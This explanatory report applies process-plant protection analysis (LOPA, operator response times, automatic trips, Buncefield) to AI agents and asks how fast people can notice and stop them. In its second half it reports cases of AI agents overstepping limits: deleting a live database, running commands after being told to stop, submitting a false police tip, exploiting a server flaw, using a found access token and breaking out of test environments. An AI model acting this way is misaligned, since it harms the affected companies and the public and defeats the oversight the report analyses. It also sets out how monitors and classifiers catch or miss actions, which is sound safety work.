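A process plant can count on an operator when the alarm doesn't depend on whatever went wrong, the response is simple and written down, and there is enough time to carry it out. Even then, engineers usually assume that one response in ten will fail. Where the operator's response would leave too much risk, they add an automatic trip.

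### Layers of protection around a petrol tank

The usual method is *layer of protection analysis*. An engineer estimates how often a fault would start an accident sequence. The engineer then lists the *independent protection layers*, safeguards that can each stop the sequence whatever caused it and whatever the other safeguards do. Each layer has a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not work when needed. The frequency of the accident is

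frequency of the initial fault × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2, and so on.

The Buncefield Standards Task Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, written after a 2005 explosion at an English fuel depot, examines how a petrol tank could overflow at an imaginary depot. The depot has three petrol tanks, and each receives one pipeline delivery a week.

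| Initial fault | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| An operator miscalculates the free space in the tank | 52 deliveries × 0.01 error × 0.1 missed by checks | 0.052 |
| Petrol meant for another tank goes into this one | 104 deliveries × 0.001 error × 0.1 missed by a colleague × 0.5 tank already nearly full | 0.0052 |
| The level gauge reads too low | Separate study of gauge failures | 0.0006 |

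Together these come to 0.0578 a year, so the tank would overflow about once in 17 years if nobody answered an alarm.

Two alarms protect it. One comes from the ordinary level gauge, and the Task Group gives the gauge and the operator together a failure probability of 0.1. This layer gets no credit when the gauge itself is the fault. The other alarm has its own float switch, mounted higher up. The equipment fails 0.7 percent of the time and the operators miss 1 percent of the alarms that do sound, so the layer's failure probability is

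0.007 + (0.993 × 0.01) ≈ 0.017.

Most overflows would kill nobody. The Task Group assumes a 40 percent chance that staff fail to notice the spill in time, a 30 percent chance that the vapour ignites, a 5 percent chance that people are close by and an 80 percent chance that between two and ten of them die. Multiplied together, these give 0.0048, or about one fatal explosion for every 200 overflows that the alarms fail to prevent. With both alarms, the frequency of a fatal explosion is

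0.0048 × [(0.0572 × 0.1 × 0.017) + (0.0006 × 0.017)] ≈ 0.0000005 a year,

or once in 1.9 million years. The target is once in a million years, so the design passes.

### When the tank needs an automatic trip

Removing the credit for operators changes the result. An SIS, the automatic equipment that would replace them, is graded by *safety integrity level* (SIL). A SIL 1 system reduces risk by a factor of between 10 and 100, SIL 2 by between 100 and 1,000, and SIL 3 by between 1,000 and 10,000. The table shows the Task Group's numbers applied to three levels of credit.

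| Alarm responses credited | Fatal explosion | Further reduction needed | Automatic trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Once in 1.9 million years | None | None |
| Gauge alarm only | Once in 33,000 years | 30 times | SIL 1 |
| Neither | Once in 3,600 years | 280 times | SIL 2 |

A factor of 280 corresponds to a failure probability of 0.0036. The Task Group also describes an automatic shutdown with a failure probability of 0.005, which is within the SIL 2 range but would just miss that target on its own. The designer therefore has to check the failure probability as well as the SIL rating.

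The last row still relies partly on people, because the 40 percent figure assumes that staff may see the spill on camera or smell it. Without that assumption, the trip would have to reduce the risk by a factor of almost 700, which is still within SIL 2.

The design that passes also depends on treating the operator's response to the gauge alarm as independent of the original fault. The most common fault is an operator's miscalculation, and the same operator may be the one who answers the alarm. A successor body, the Process Safety Leadership Group, is stricter in its final report, also called *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. The group advises that the simplest course is to assume that a person who caused the problem will not respond correctly to the alarm. If the gauge alarm gets no credit after a miscalculation but keeps its credit for other faults, the frequency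 rises to about once in 230,000 years, more than four times the target.

Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, go further and normally rule out everyone in the same workgroup, including supervisors, because colleagues come to trust one another. If the whole control room counts as one workgroup, the estimate for the tank goes almost back to once in 3,600 years, and the tank needs a SIL 2 trip. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates these sites, found this kind of double counting and overly optimistic estimates of human error when it reviewed early studies of tank overfills.

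### How much time the operator has

An operator's response has to fit within the process safety time. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, defines this as the time from the failure to the hazardous event. The operator has less time than that, because the alarm sounds some time after the failure.

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, therefore count from the alarm. They divide the distance between the alarm setting and the equipment's limit by the speed at which the reading changes. In a chemical plant they studied, an alarm sounds when gas leaving a compressor reaches 80°C, and the limit is 120°C. If the temperature rose by 5°C a minute, the operator would have

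(120 − 80) ÷ 5 = 8 minutes.

The engineers then simulated three faults in the plant: a temperature rise, a pressure rise and a falling liquid level. All three developed too fast for an operator to respond in time, so the engineers did not count the alarms as protection.

The available time has to cover four things:

- **Detection:** the instrument registers the problem and someone notices the alarm.
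- **Decision:** the operator works out what is wrong and what to do.
- **Action:** someone presses a button, or walks to a valve and closes it.
- **Process lag:** the flow, temperature or pressure takes time to respond.

Detection can be the longest step. If a plant relies on a worker noticing a fault during rounds every four hours, detection alone can take four hours (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026, *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*).

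At the imaginary depot, the upper alarm sounds 40 minutes before the tank overflows. The Task Group puts the slowest response at 30 minutes, which would leave 10 minutes to spare. It does not break down the 30 minutes, but they might consist of 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 5 to decide, 20 to reach and close the valve, and 3 for the flow to stop.

The depot pays for those 40 minutes in storage space. Petrol arrives at 250 cubic metres an hour, so the space above the alarm has to hold

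250 × (40 ÷ 60) ≈ 167 cubic metres.

An automatic valve that stopped the flow in two minutes, the time the Leadership Group allows in one of its examples, would need only about 8.

### Minimum response times

Industry guides suggest how many minutes an operator should have, but the main standards do not set a single minimum. IEC 61511 gives 0.1 as a typical probability that an operator fails to answer an alarm, but does not specify the response time this assumes. The international and American alarm management standards, IEC 62682 and ISA-18.2, leave engineers to work out and record the response time for each alarm.

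More specific advice comes from EEMUA 191, an alarm guide by a British association of equipment users, and from *Layer of Protection Analysis*, a book by the American chemical engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety. Bridges and colleagues add figures from their consulting work.

| Source | Time for the operator | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | No fixed number of minutes | Standard |
| IEC 62682 and ISA-18.2 | Set for each alarm | Standards |
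| EEMUA 191, as Akintoye and Harrow report it | 20 to 30 minutes for a safety alarm | Recommendation |
| *Layer of Protection Analysis*, as the Task Group reports it | 10 minutes for a failure probability of 0.1, 40 minutes for 0.01 | Guideline |
| Bridges and colleagues | More than 5 minutes from the control room, more than 10 in the plant | Custom |

The 10 and 40 minutes match figures from nuclear power. Bridges and colleagues, citing Swain's handbook, put the chance that control room staff diagnose a problem correctly at 90 percent within 10 minutes and 99 percent within 40. They use 10 minutes as the usual time for a decision, or 5 in a simple plant. The handbook's time-reliability curve came mainly from expert opinion, so the chemical industry's figures may have no firmer basis than the nuclear ones.

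Bridges and colleagues also prefer the time from the alarm to the last useful action to be no more than half the process safety time. Whether the response for the petrol tank meets this criterion depends on when the process safety time starts. If it starts at the alarm, it is 40 minutes, so the 30-minute response exceeds the 20 minutes allowed. The same response is well within the limit if the time is counted from the miscalculation at the start of the 12-hour delivery.

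### Britain's two classes of safety alarm

HSE separates safety alarms by how much risk reduction a company claims for them. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets the boundary at a factor of 10, or a failure probability of 0.1.

| | Low integrity safety instrumented alarm function | Safety instrumented alarm function |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction claimed | Up to 10 times | More than 10 times |
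| Failure probability | 0.1 or higher | Below 0.1 |
| Treated as an SIS | No | Yes, under IEC 61511 |

In either class, the company has to count the whole chain: the sensor, the alarm, the operator, and the valve or pump the operator uses. Alarms in both classes also need more training, testing and documentation than ordinary alarms.

The boundary matters because IEC 61511 lets a company claim that an alarm reduces risk by a factor of at most 10 if it runs through the plant's normal control system. To claim more, the company has to build the alarm as an SIS, and the Leadership Group also wants a specialist to assess how the operator observes, diagnoses, plans and acts. The petrol tank's upper alarm falls in the higher class because its failure probability of 0.017 corresponds to a factor of about 59.

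The Leadership Group follows EEMUA 191 in rejecting any claim of SIL 2 or better for a function that includes an operator, so a plant can count on that function to reduce risk by a factor of 100 at most. HSE likewise gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator's action fails and 0.01 as the best.

### How much credit companies allow

Companies disagree widely about how much credit to give an operator's response to an alarm. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) surveyed more than 200 safety practitioners worldwide. Some of their companies gave alarms no credit in a layer of protection analysis, while others allowed a risk reduction factor of 100. Dow Chemical's approach is between these. In *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, Stack and Delanoy describe a 15-minute assessment that tests whether a factor of 10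 is justified. The assessment can indicate that a higher factor might be possible, but it can't prove a factor of 100.

Bridges and Clark report that some companies refuse to count on an operator answering an alarm because they find human error so hard to estimate and measure. In Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a former HSE inspector goes further, saying that the safety of a major hazard must not depend on a person responding to an alarm.

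Bridges and colleagues defend relying on operators, arguing that instruments also fail and that a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. They accept that a procedure and a training course are not enough to justify claiming a tenfold reduction in risk. The company must also show, preferably through drills, that its operators can respond correctly in time.

In the reported drills, a supervisor or engineer handed an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. Three companies ran 98 drills covering 12 alarms. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes. Operators were allowed 10 to 30 minutes, and none failed.

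If all 98 drills measured the same skill, the failure rate is probably below about 3 percent. But no alarm had more than 12 drills, and 12 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 22 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 10 percent would take 29 successes in a row. The companies argue that operators respond in much the same way to similar alarms, so a sample can represent the whole group. This assumption is plausible for simple responses, but the claimed factor of 10 depends on it.

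The consultants' own scoring method shows how much else has to go right. It starts with a failure probability of 0.0008 and adjusts it for practice, fatigue, the quality of procedures and other conditions. With one drill a year and everything else in good order, the estimate is

0.0008 × 250^0.6 ≈ 0.022.

They consider slight fatigue normal in the process industry, and it doubles the estimate. They also consider it normal for written procedures to be no more than 75 percent accurate, which multiplies the estimate by 20. Together these raise it to about 0.88, and the method allows no credit for an operator's response when the estimate is above 0.1. By this estimate, a typical plant would have to correct its procedures before it could count on its operators.

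### Alarm floods and Milford Haven

Because the operator received a card, the drills did not test one of the hardest parts of a real emergency, which is noticing the alarm among others. In an *alarm flood*, alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example.

On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The operators kept part of the plant running and struggled to stabilise it. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up in a vessel and then overfilled the system that carries waste gas to the flare. A pipe broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded about five hours after the first disruption.

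HSE's investigation found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. This rate was about 25 times IChemE's threshold. Each alarm might have been easy to answer on its own, but an analyst who took separate credit for the response to several of them would have missed that the same two people had to answer them all at once.

The Task Group considered its error rates cautious because Swain's handbook gives a rate of 1 in 10,000 for a single operator responding to an alarm. But it also noted that such low rates do not apply during alarm floods, when the operator is under severe stress. Alarm floods were still a problem in 2022, when a fire killed workers at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), lists alarm flood among the safety issues.

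### What makes an automatic trip dependable

An SIS avoids these human problems but can fail in its own ways, some of which nobody notices until the trip is needed. Engineers take four main precautions against SIS failures.

The Leadership Group prefers overfill protection that is automatic and is physically and electrically separate from the tank's ordinary gauge, so that one fault can't disable both. It also wants a manual way to stop the delivery, but doesn't count this as part of the automatic function.

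A valve can be made to fail safe with a spring that closes it when its air or power supply fails, so a broken cable stops the flow of petrol. Some electric valves stay where they are when the power goes off. The Leadership Group wants these to have a backup supply, and an alert for the operator when the main supply is lost.

Engineers can install several sensors and choose how many must signal a problem before the system trips, an arrangement called voting. Suppose each sensor has a 1 percent chance of missing a high level when one occurs, and a 1 percent chance of giving a false signal in a year.

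| Sensors that must agree | Chance of missing a high level | Chance of a false trip in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 of 2 | 0.01 percent | 2 percent |
| 2 of 2 | 2 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03 percent | 0.03 percent |

Two-out-of-three voting protects well against both kinds of failure. The figures assume that the sensors fail independently and that false signals in the same year coincide. But three identical sensors with the same design fault could all miss the high level.

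**Proof tests.** A float switch may sit unused for years, and staff won't know that it has seized unless they test it. If a device fails at a steady rate, its average failure probability is roughly the failure rate multiplied by half the time between tests. The petrol tank's upper alarm has a failure probability of 0.007 with a test every six months, which implies a hidden failure about once in 36 years. With a test only every five years, the figure would be

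(1 ÷ 36) × (5 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.07,

ten times worse with the same equipment.

### The cost of spurious trips

Suppose each spurious (false) trip costs a plant $2 million in lost output and repairs. Based on the figures in the voting table, false trips would cost about $40,000 a year with a system that trips on either of two sensors, and about $600 with a two-out-of-three system. The third sensor would be worth buying if it cost less than about $39,000 a year to own.

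Stopping the flow can also create hazards. Closing a valve suddenly on moving liquid sends a pressure surge back along the pipe. The Leadership Group warns that this can damage pipework and the flexible hoses that connect a ship to the shore. The Task Group says that if the petrol comes directly from a refinery unit, closing the tank's valve leaves the unit's output with nowhere to go. A designer may therefore need to make the valve close more slowly, protect the pipe or provide another tank before automating the shutdown.

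Frequent false trips may also tempt staff to override the system. The Leadership Group advises against any override while a tank is filling. If an override is unavoidable, the group calls for a risk assessment, an authorised signature, a time limit and a record passed to the next shift.

### Buncefield

The Buncefield depot, north of London, had alarms for its operators and an automatic trip. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards, describes the sequence of events.

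| Time on 11 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:05 | The level gauge sticks while the tank continues to fill |
| By 5:37 | Petrol spills from vents in the roof |
| 6:01 | Staff press the fire alarm button |
| Moments later | The vapour cloud explodes |

The gauge's three alarms could not sound because the reading never reached their settings. Control room staff habitually relied on alarms to know when a tank was nearly full. About two and a half hours passed between the gauge sticking and the overflow, far longer than any minimum in the industry guides, but nobody knew there was anything to respond to.

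A separate high-level switch should then have closed the valves and sounded another alarm. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The maintenance contractor's staff thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they did not fit it. After periodic tests, they left the lever either in the position that disabled the switch or free to fall into it.

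The gauge had stuck repeatedly since the tank was serviced that August. Howard (2013), in *The Buncefield Incident*, notes that it kept sticking after each repair visit, and that nobody appears to have considered replacing the part involved.

Members of the public and tanker drivers noticed the vapour and told staff. The fire alarm button also started a firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped by the time the cloud exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

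After an automatic trip failed, the independent investigation board still preferred automatic protection to relying on operators. Its *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* called for overflow protection that is automatic and separate from the tank's gauge, and for regular proof tests of the switch and shut-off system.

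## How fast do AI agents cause damage, and how fast do people notice and stop them?

AI agents have wiped out a company's data in seconds, and people have taken from a few minutes to several months to find out what an agent had done. Nobody could have reacted in time in the fastest cases, while in the slowest, people had plenty of time but didn't know they needed to respond, as with the stuck gauge at Buncefield.

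A timeline for an agent incident can be modeled on ONR's timeline for a nuclear plant. It starts with the first harmful action, followed by the first signal to a person, the person's decision, the end of the harm, and the recovery. The accounts of the incidents below omit some of these times.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database.

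Most of the times below come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder Crane's own account. The last one comes from *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

| Time after the command | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent tells Railway, the cloud provider, to delete the volume |
| 9 s | The database and the backups stored with it are gone |
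| Within 10 min | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive |
| More than 30 h | Railway still can't say whether it can recover the data |
| About 3 days | Railway has recovered the data |

The agent needed only one request to do all this. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that Railway's programming interface ran such a request immediately, with no way to undo it. Even a response in 7 seconds, typical of the quickest crews in Oak Ridge's simulator, would probably have been too late, because stopping the agent would not have cancelled a request it had already sent.

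Someone watching could have acted earlier, because the agent had to find an access token, which works like a password for software, before it could delete the volume. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane does not say how long the search took. Opening that file was also an ambiguous signal, since coding agents read a lot of files. Oak Ridge's crews typically needed more than a minute when they had to interpret a signal, even though they were expecting trouble.

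The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not asked for. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but the instructions did not prevent the deletion.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from Crane's customers, who had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Recovery took days of work by people who had no part in the original mistake. Railway (2026) now holds deletions made through its programming interface for 48 hours, which gives customers time to notice them.

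A second case was slightly slower. According to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, a developer wrote on Reddit in September 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, which makes the story hard to check. If the numbers are right, the average rate was

48,218 ÷ 103 ≈ 470 files a second.

One command can delete a whole folder, so the agent may have made fewer than 470 decisions a second. The number of commands an agent runs per second is therefore a poor guide to how fast it can do harm.

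Unlike the PocketOS deletion, this one might have been worth interrupting. If the files were deleted at a steady rate, stopping after 10 seconds would have saved about 90 percent of the 48,218 files, and stopping after a minute would have saved about 40 percent. A developer who was watching the screen and understood at once could have limited the damage, but one who was away would have lost every file.

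### Checking commands before they run

When a command does harm in seconds, a person's best chance of preventing it is to check the command before it runs. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, and it waits as long as the user takes to answer. The time limits that operators face in a control room therefore don't apply.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of requests stop looking closely at what they approve. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that the problem is real and thinks asking people to click "OK" every few steps will clearly not produce safe behaviour.

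Many users stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses customer usage records from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people with 750 sessions.

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 percent of them. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving every step is impractical when a task has many.

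Only 0.8 percent of the sampled actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would take about eight irreversible ones. A person who had to approve only those eight could check each one carefully, but someone or something would first have to identify them correctly.

The PocketOS deletion shows why that is hard. If a person had deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard, Railway would have kept the data for 48 hours. The agent deleted it by another route, which erased the data immediately. Whether the deletion could be reversed depended on a detail of Railway's system that the customer didn't know about.

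Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the actions behind these figures, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff could not inspect the underlying data by hand. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. The 73 percent figure could be too low, because a customer may have people reviewing an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic can't see. But a safety engineer would require much more than a person being "involved in some way" before counting on an operator to act.

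### Damage that takes minutes or hours

If an agent does harm gradually, a person watching may have time to stop it. The time available depends partly on how long the agent works before it returns control to the user. Anthropic measured this in Claude Code as the length of a *turn*, which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

| Measure in Claude Code | Result |
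|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds |
| Length exceeded by 1 in 1,000 turns, late September 2025 | Under 25 minutes |
| Length exceeded by 1 in 1,000 turns, early January 2026 | Over 45 minutes |
| Turns interrupted by new users | 5 percent |
| Turns interrupted by experienced users | About 9 percent |

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, possibly because many new users had joined. Anthropic expected these patterns to shift as models improved.

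If a company did not count on anyone to act in the first 30 minutes of a turn, it would have to treat nearly all of its Claude Code turns as unsupervised, even with the user at the keyboard, because they end within that time. In the rare turn that runs longer, it could count on a person after the first 30 minutes.

Experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often while it works, which suggests they haven't simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic sees this as a shift from checking every action to watching for trouble.

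But an interruption rate is a poor measure of how reliably people prevent harm. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32 percent of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Suppose that one turn in 1,000 contains a harmful action. Users who interrupt 9 percent of turns might catch all of those actions or none. To calculate a probability of failure on demand, as a process engineer would, someone would have to count the harmful actions and how many of them people stopped in time. The time from each signal to an effective stop would matter as much as the number of interruptions.

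The same records can't show how fast agents generally act. Anthropic could not reliably link the actions of its customers' agents into sessions, so it analysed each action separately and couldn't reconstruct the sequence of an agent's actions.

Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. These questions can give a person a chance to step in without having watched every move. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments, and the PocketOS agent did not ask before it deleted the volume.

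One person may also supervise several agents. If someone runs three, and each finishes a turn every 45 seconds and immediately starts another, a turn ends every 15 seconds on average. That is 40 turns in ten minutes, four times IChemE's threshold for an alarm flood. Most finished turns are less urgent than an alarm, but the person has to look at each one to tell which are urgent.

Noticing a problem in time doesn't help if the attempt to stop it fails. Crane describes a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING." The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. The user had noticed the problem, but the message could only work if the agent obeyed it. To avoid a similar dependence, the NRC's draft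 guidance puts a nuclear plant's manual controls downstream of the protection computers.

A reported attack on an unnamed company suggests that AI agents can do damage within minutes that staff don't notice for hours. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* summarises what David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told CNN about the attack on the company, one of his customers. According to Kennedy, AI agents got past the company's login checks, stole data and encrypted its entire file system within 14 minutes. Staff noticed about four and a half hours after that, or perhaps after the attack began, when systems started to produce errors and restart. Nobody has independently verified the account.

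Taking Kennedy's times as correct, suppose that staff needed 5 minutes to disconnect the company's systems from the network. An alarm in the first

14 − 5 = 9 minutes

would have let them stop the attack before it finished. With the warning they actually had, even an instant reaction would have come more than four hours too late. Training them to disconnect the systems in 2 minutes instead of 5 would have made no difference.

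### Actions that nobody noticed

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One of the pages had a form for the public to submit tips about the case.

The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area at the time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

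The dates come from the police statement in 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) and from Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Days after the tip | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | 0 | The model submits the tip |
| 28 September | 72 | Anthropic discovers it |
| 7 October | 81 | Anthropic tells the police |
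| 9 October | 83 | Anthropic publishes its report |

Anthropic says it shared the finding with the police on 8 October. The two sides met that day, which may explain the difference.

The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Police officials didn't explain why it went there, so the good outcome may have been partly luck. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable."

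A person watching the test could have stopped the model before it submitted the form, but would have had to recognise the problem without help from the instructions, which the model had arguably followed. Most of the possible harm could still have been prevented after the form was submitted, because a false tip does its damage when investigators act on it. A phone call the next morning would probably have been soon enough.

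This makes reaction speed almost irrelevant. Suppose Anthropic had needed an hour to understand the problem and contact the police once it knew about the tip. Halving that hour would have saved 30 minutes, compared with 36 days from halving the time it took to discover the tip.

Nine more days passed between the discovery and the call to the police, while Anthropic completed a technical review. In SiliconANGLE's *Why 'human in the loop' falls short* (2026), the analyst Jason Bloomberg argues that agents act in seconds, while the meetings, approvals and legal reviews that govern them take hours to months. He gives no measurements, but the nine-day delay fits his description.

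The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's report. In another, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, and used it to copy the script's own code. It then used a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. In another case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

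Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning the model works around a restriction when it can't complete its task. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

The university case took several steps, and a person who understood them could have intervened at any point before the last. But each step looked like progress on a legitimate task, so someone who only checked whether the analysis was getting done might have thought it was going well.

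Anthropic found some earlier break-ins only because OpenAI disclosed one. In July 2026, OpenAI said its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, about one in every 47,000 runs.

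No person could realistically have watched all those runs. Even at one minute each, reading the records would take

141,006 ÷ 60 ≈ 2,350 hours,

which is more than a year of full-time work. The review also missed a separate batch of records. That batch included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic disclosed it in September, more than seven months after the break-in.

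## What could stop an AI agent without a person?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database finished in nine seconds, so only an automatic stop could have interrupted it. A company can build such a stop from the same parts as a plant trip, most of which already exist as software. They work well on things that are easy to count, such as money and commands, but less well when the harm depends on what an action means.

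The table sets the parts of an overfill trip on a petrol tank beside those for an agent that issues refunds.

| Part | Petrol tank | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measured variable | Level in the tank | Money refunded so far |
| Limit | High-level mark | A fixed sum |
| Logic | A separate trip system | The payment service |
| Means of stopping | A valve closes | The service rejects further refunds |
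| Safe state | No petrol flows in | The agent can draft refunds but not issue them |
| Restart rule | Staff find the cause, then reset | Staff check the refunds, then reset |

### Measuring and limiting what an agent does

In late 2025, two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, report that the team had set no stop conditions or budget and was not monitoring costs in real time. If the costs built up evenly, a limit of $100 a day would have stopped the loop after about

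(100 ÷ 47,000) × 11 × 24 ≈ 0.56 hours,

or 34 minutes. Ye and Tan also compared eight common toolkits for building agents. All eight let a developer cap the number of steps and the running time, but none has a built-in budget in money.

Developers who add a spending limit themselves can still get it wrong. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 cases of agents overspending, drawn from public bug reports. The cases show how limits fail but not how often. Many limits count the cost of a call to the AI model only after the call, when the customer already owes the money.

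Agents that share a budget can also overspend together. Suppose they have spent $95 of $100, and two of them each want to spend $5. If both check the balance before either has paid, both go ahead and the total reaches $105. Khan found this kind of race condition in 11 cases. In a test, agents overspent in all 30 runs with an unprotected counter, and in none of 30 when only one agent could use the counter at a time.

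A safer method is to reserve the money first. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, sets aside the most that an action could use before sending it, then releases whatever is left over. Khan's default version reserved four to six times what calls actually cost, so it could refuse a call that would have fitted the budget. The method can also reserve too little for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual cap on output does not cover.

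Some useful stop conditions are harder to express as a number. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, lists an exhausted budget, repeated contradictory observations and missing evidence as stop conditions. Detecting the last two takes judgement, usually by another AI model. The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that such monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

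### Keeping the logic outside the agent

Writing a limit into an agent's instructions does not enforce it. Ye and Tan cite experiments in which language models often exceeded tight token budgets set in their prompts. (Tokens are the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for.) Process plants keep their trips separate from normal control for a similar reason.

Scientists at the Advanced Photon Source, a laboratory near Chicago that produces intense X-ray beams, have applied this idea to agents that run experiments. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) advises treating such an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller." A model may misread or misapply its instructions, so every request should pass through controls that do not depend on the model.

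One proposal is to put limits on movement, speed, acceleration, exposure and the rate of commands in the instrument's firmware or control system or, where that isn't possible, in ordinary code inside the agent's tools. Suppose an agent asks to move a detector 60 millimetres along a rail, and anything beyond 50 would hit the sample. The control system rejects the request, whatever the agent's reason. The machine's existing protection stays separate and takes precedence, and a human operator can override the agent at once.

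Du and colleagues also recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, the agent can only read values through it, and staff grant write access to the few channels a task needs. No change to the agent's code can lift the restriction. A gateway like this might have saved PocketOS's database if it had been the agent's only route to the live system, because the access token the agent found would not have been enough on its own.

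The advice comes from running agents on real instruments, where engineers know how far a motor can safely travel. An office agent rarely has such a clear limit; for example, no numerical threshold separates files that someone needs from files that are safe to delete.

### Blocking, revoking and halting

Among automatic stops, blocking a tool has the most published test results. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode replaced the approval prompts described earlier as the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

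Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one clearly dangerous command among routine requests.

| | Dangerous commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6 percent |
| Classifier | 937 | 89 percent |
| Either one | 943 | 89.6 percent |

The testers did worse as sessions went on. Their rate fell from about 17 percent to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. But people may still add little as a second layer, since the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through (last row).

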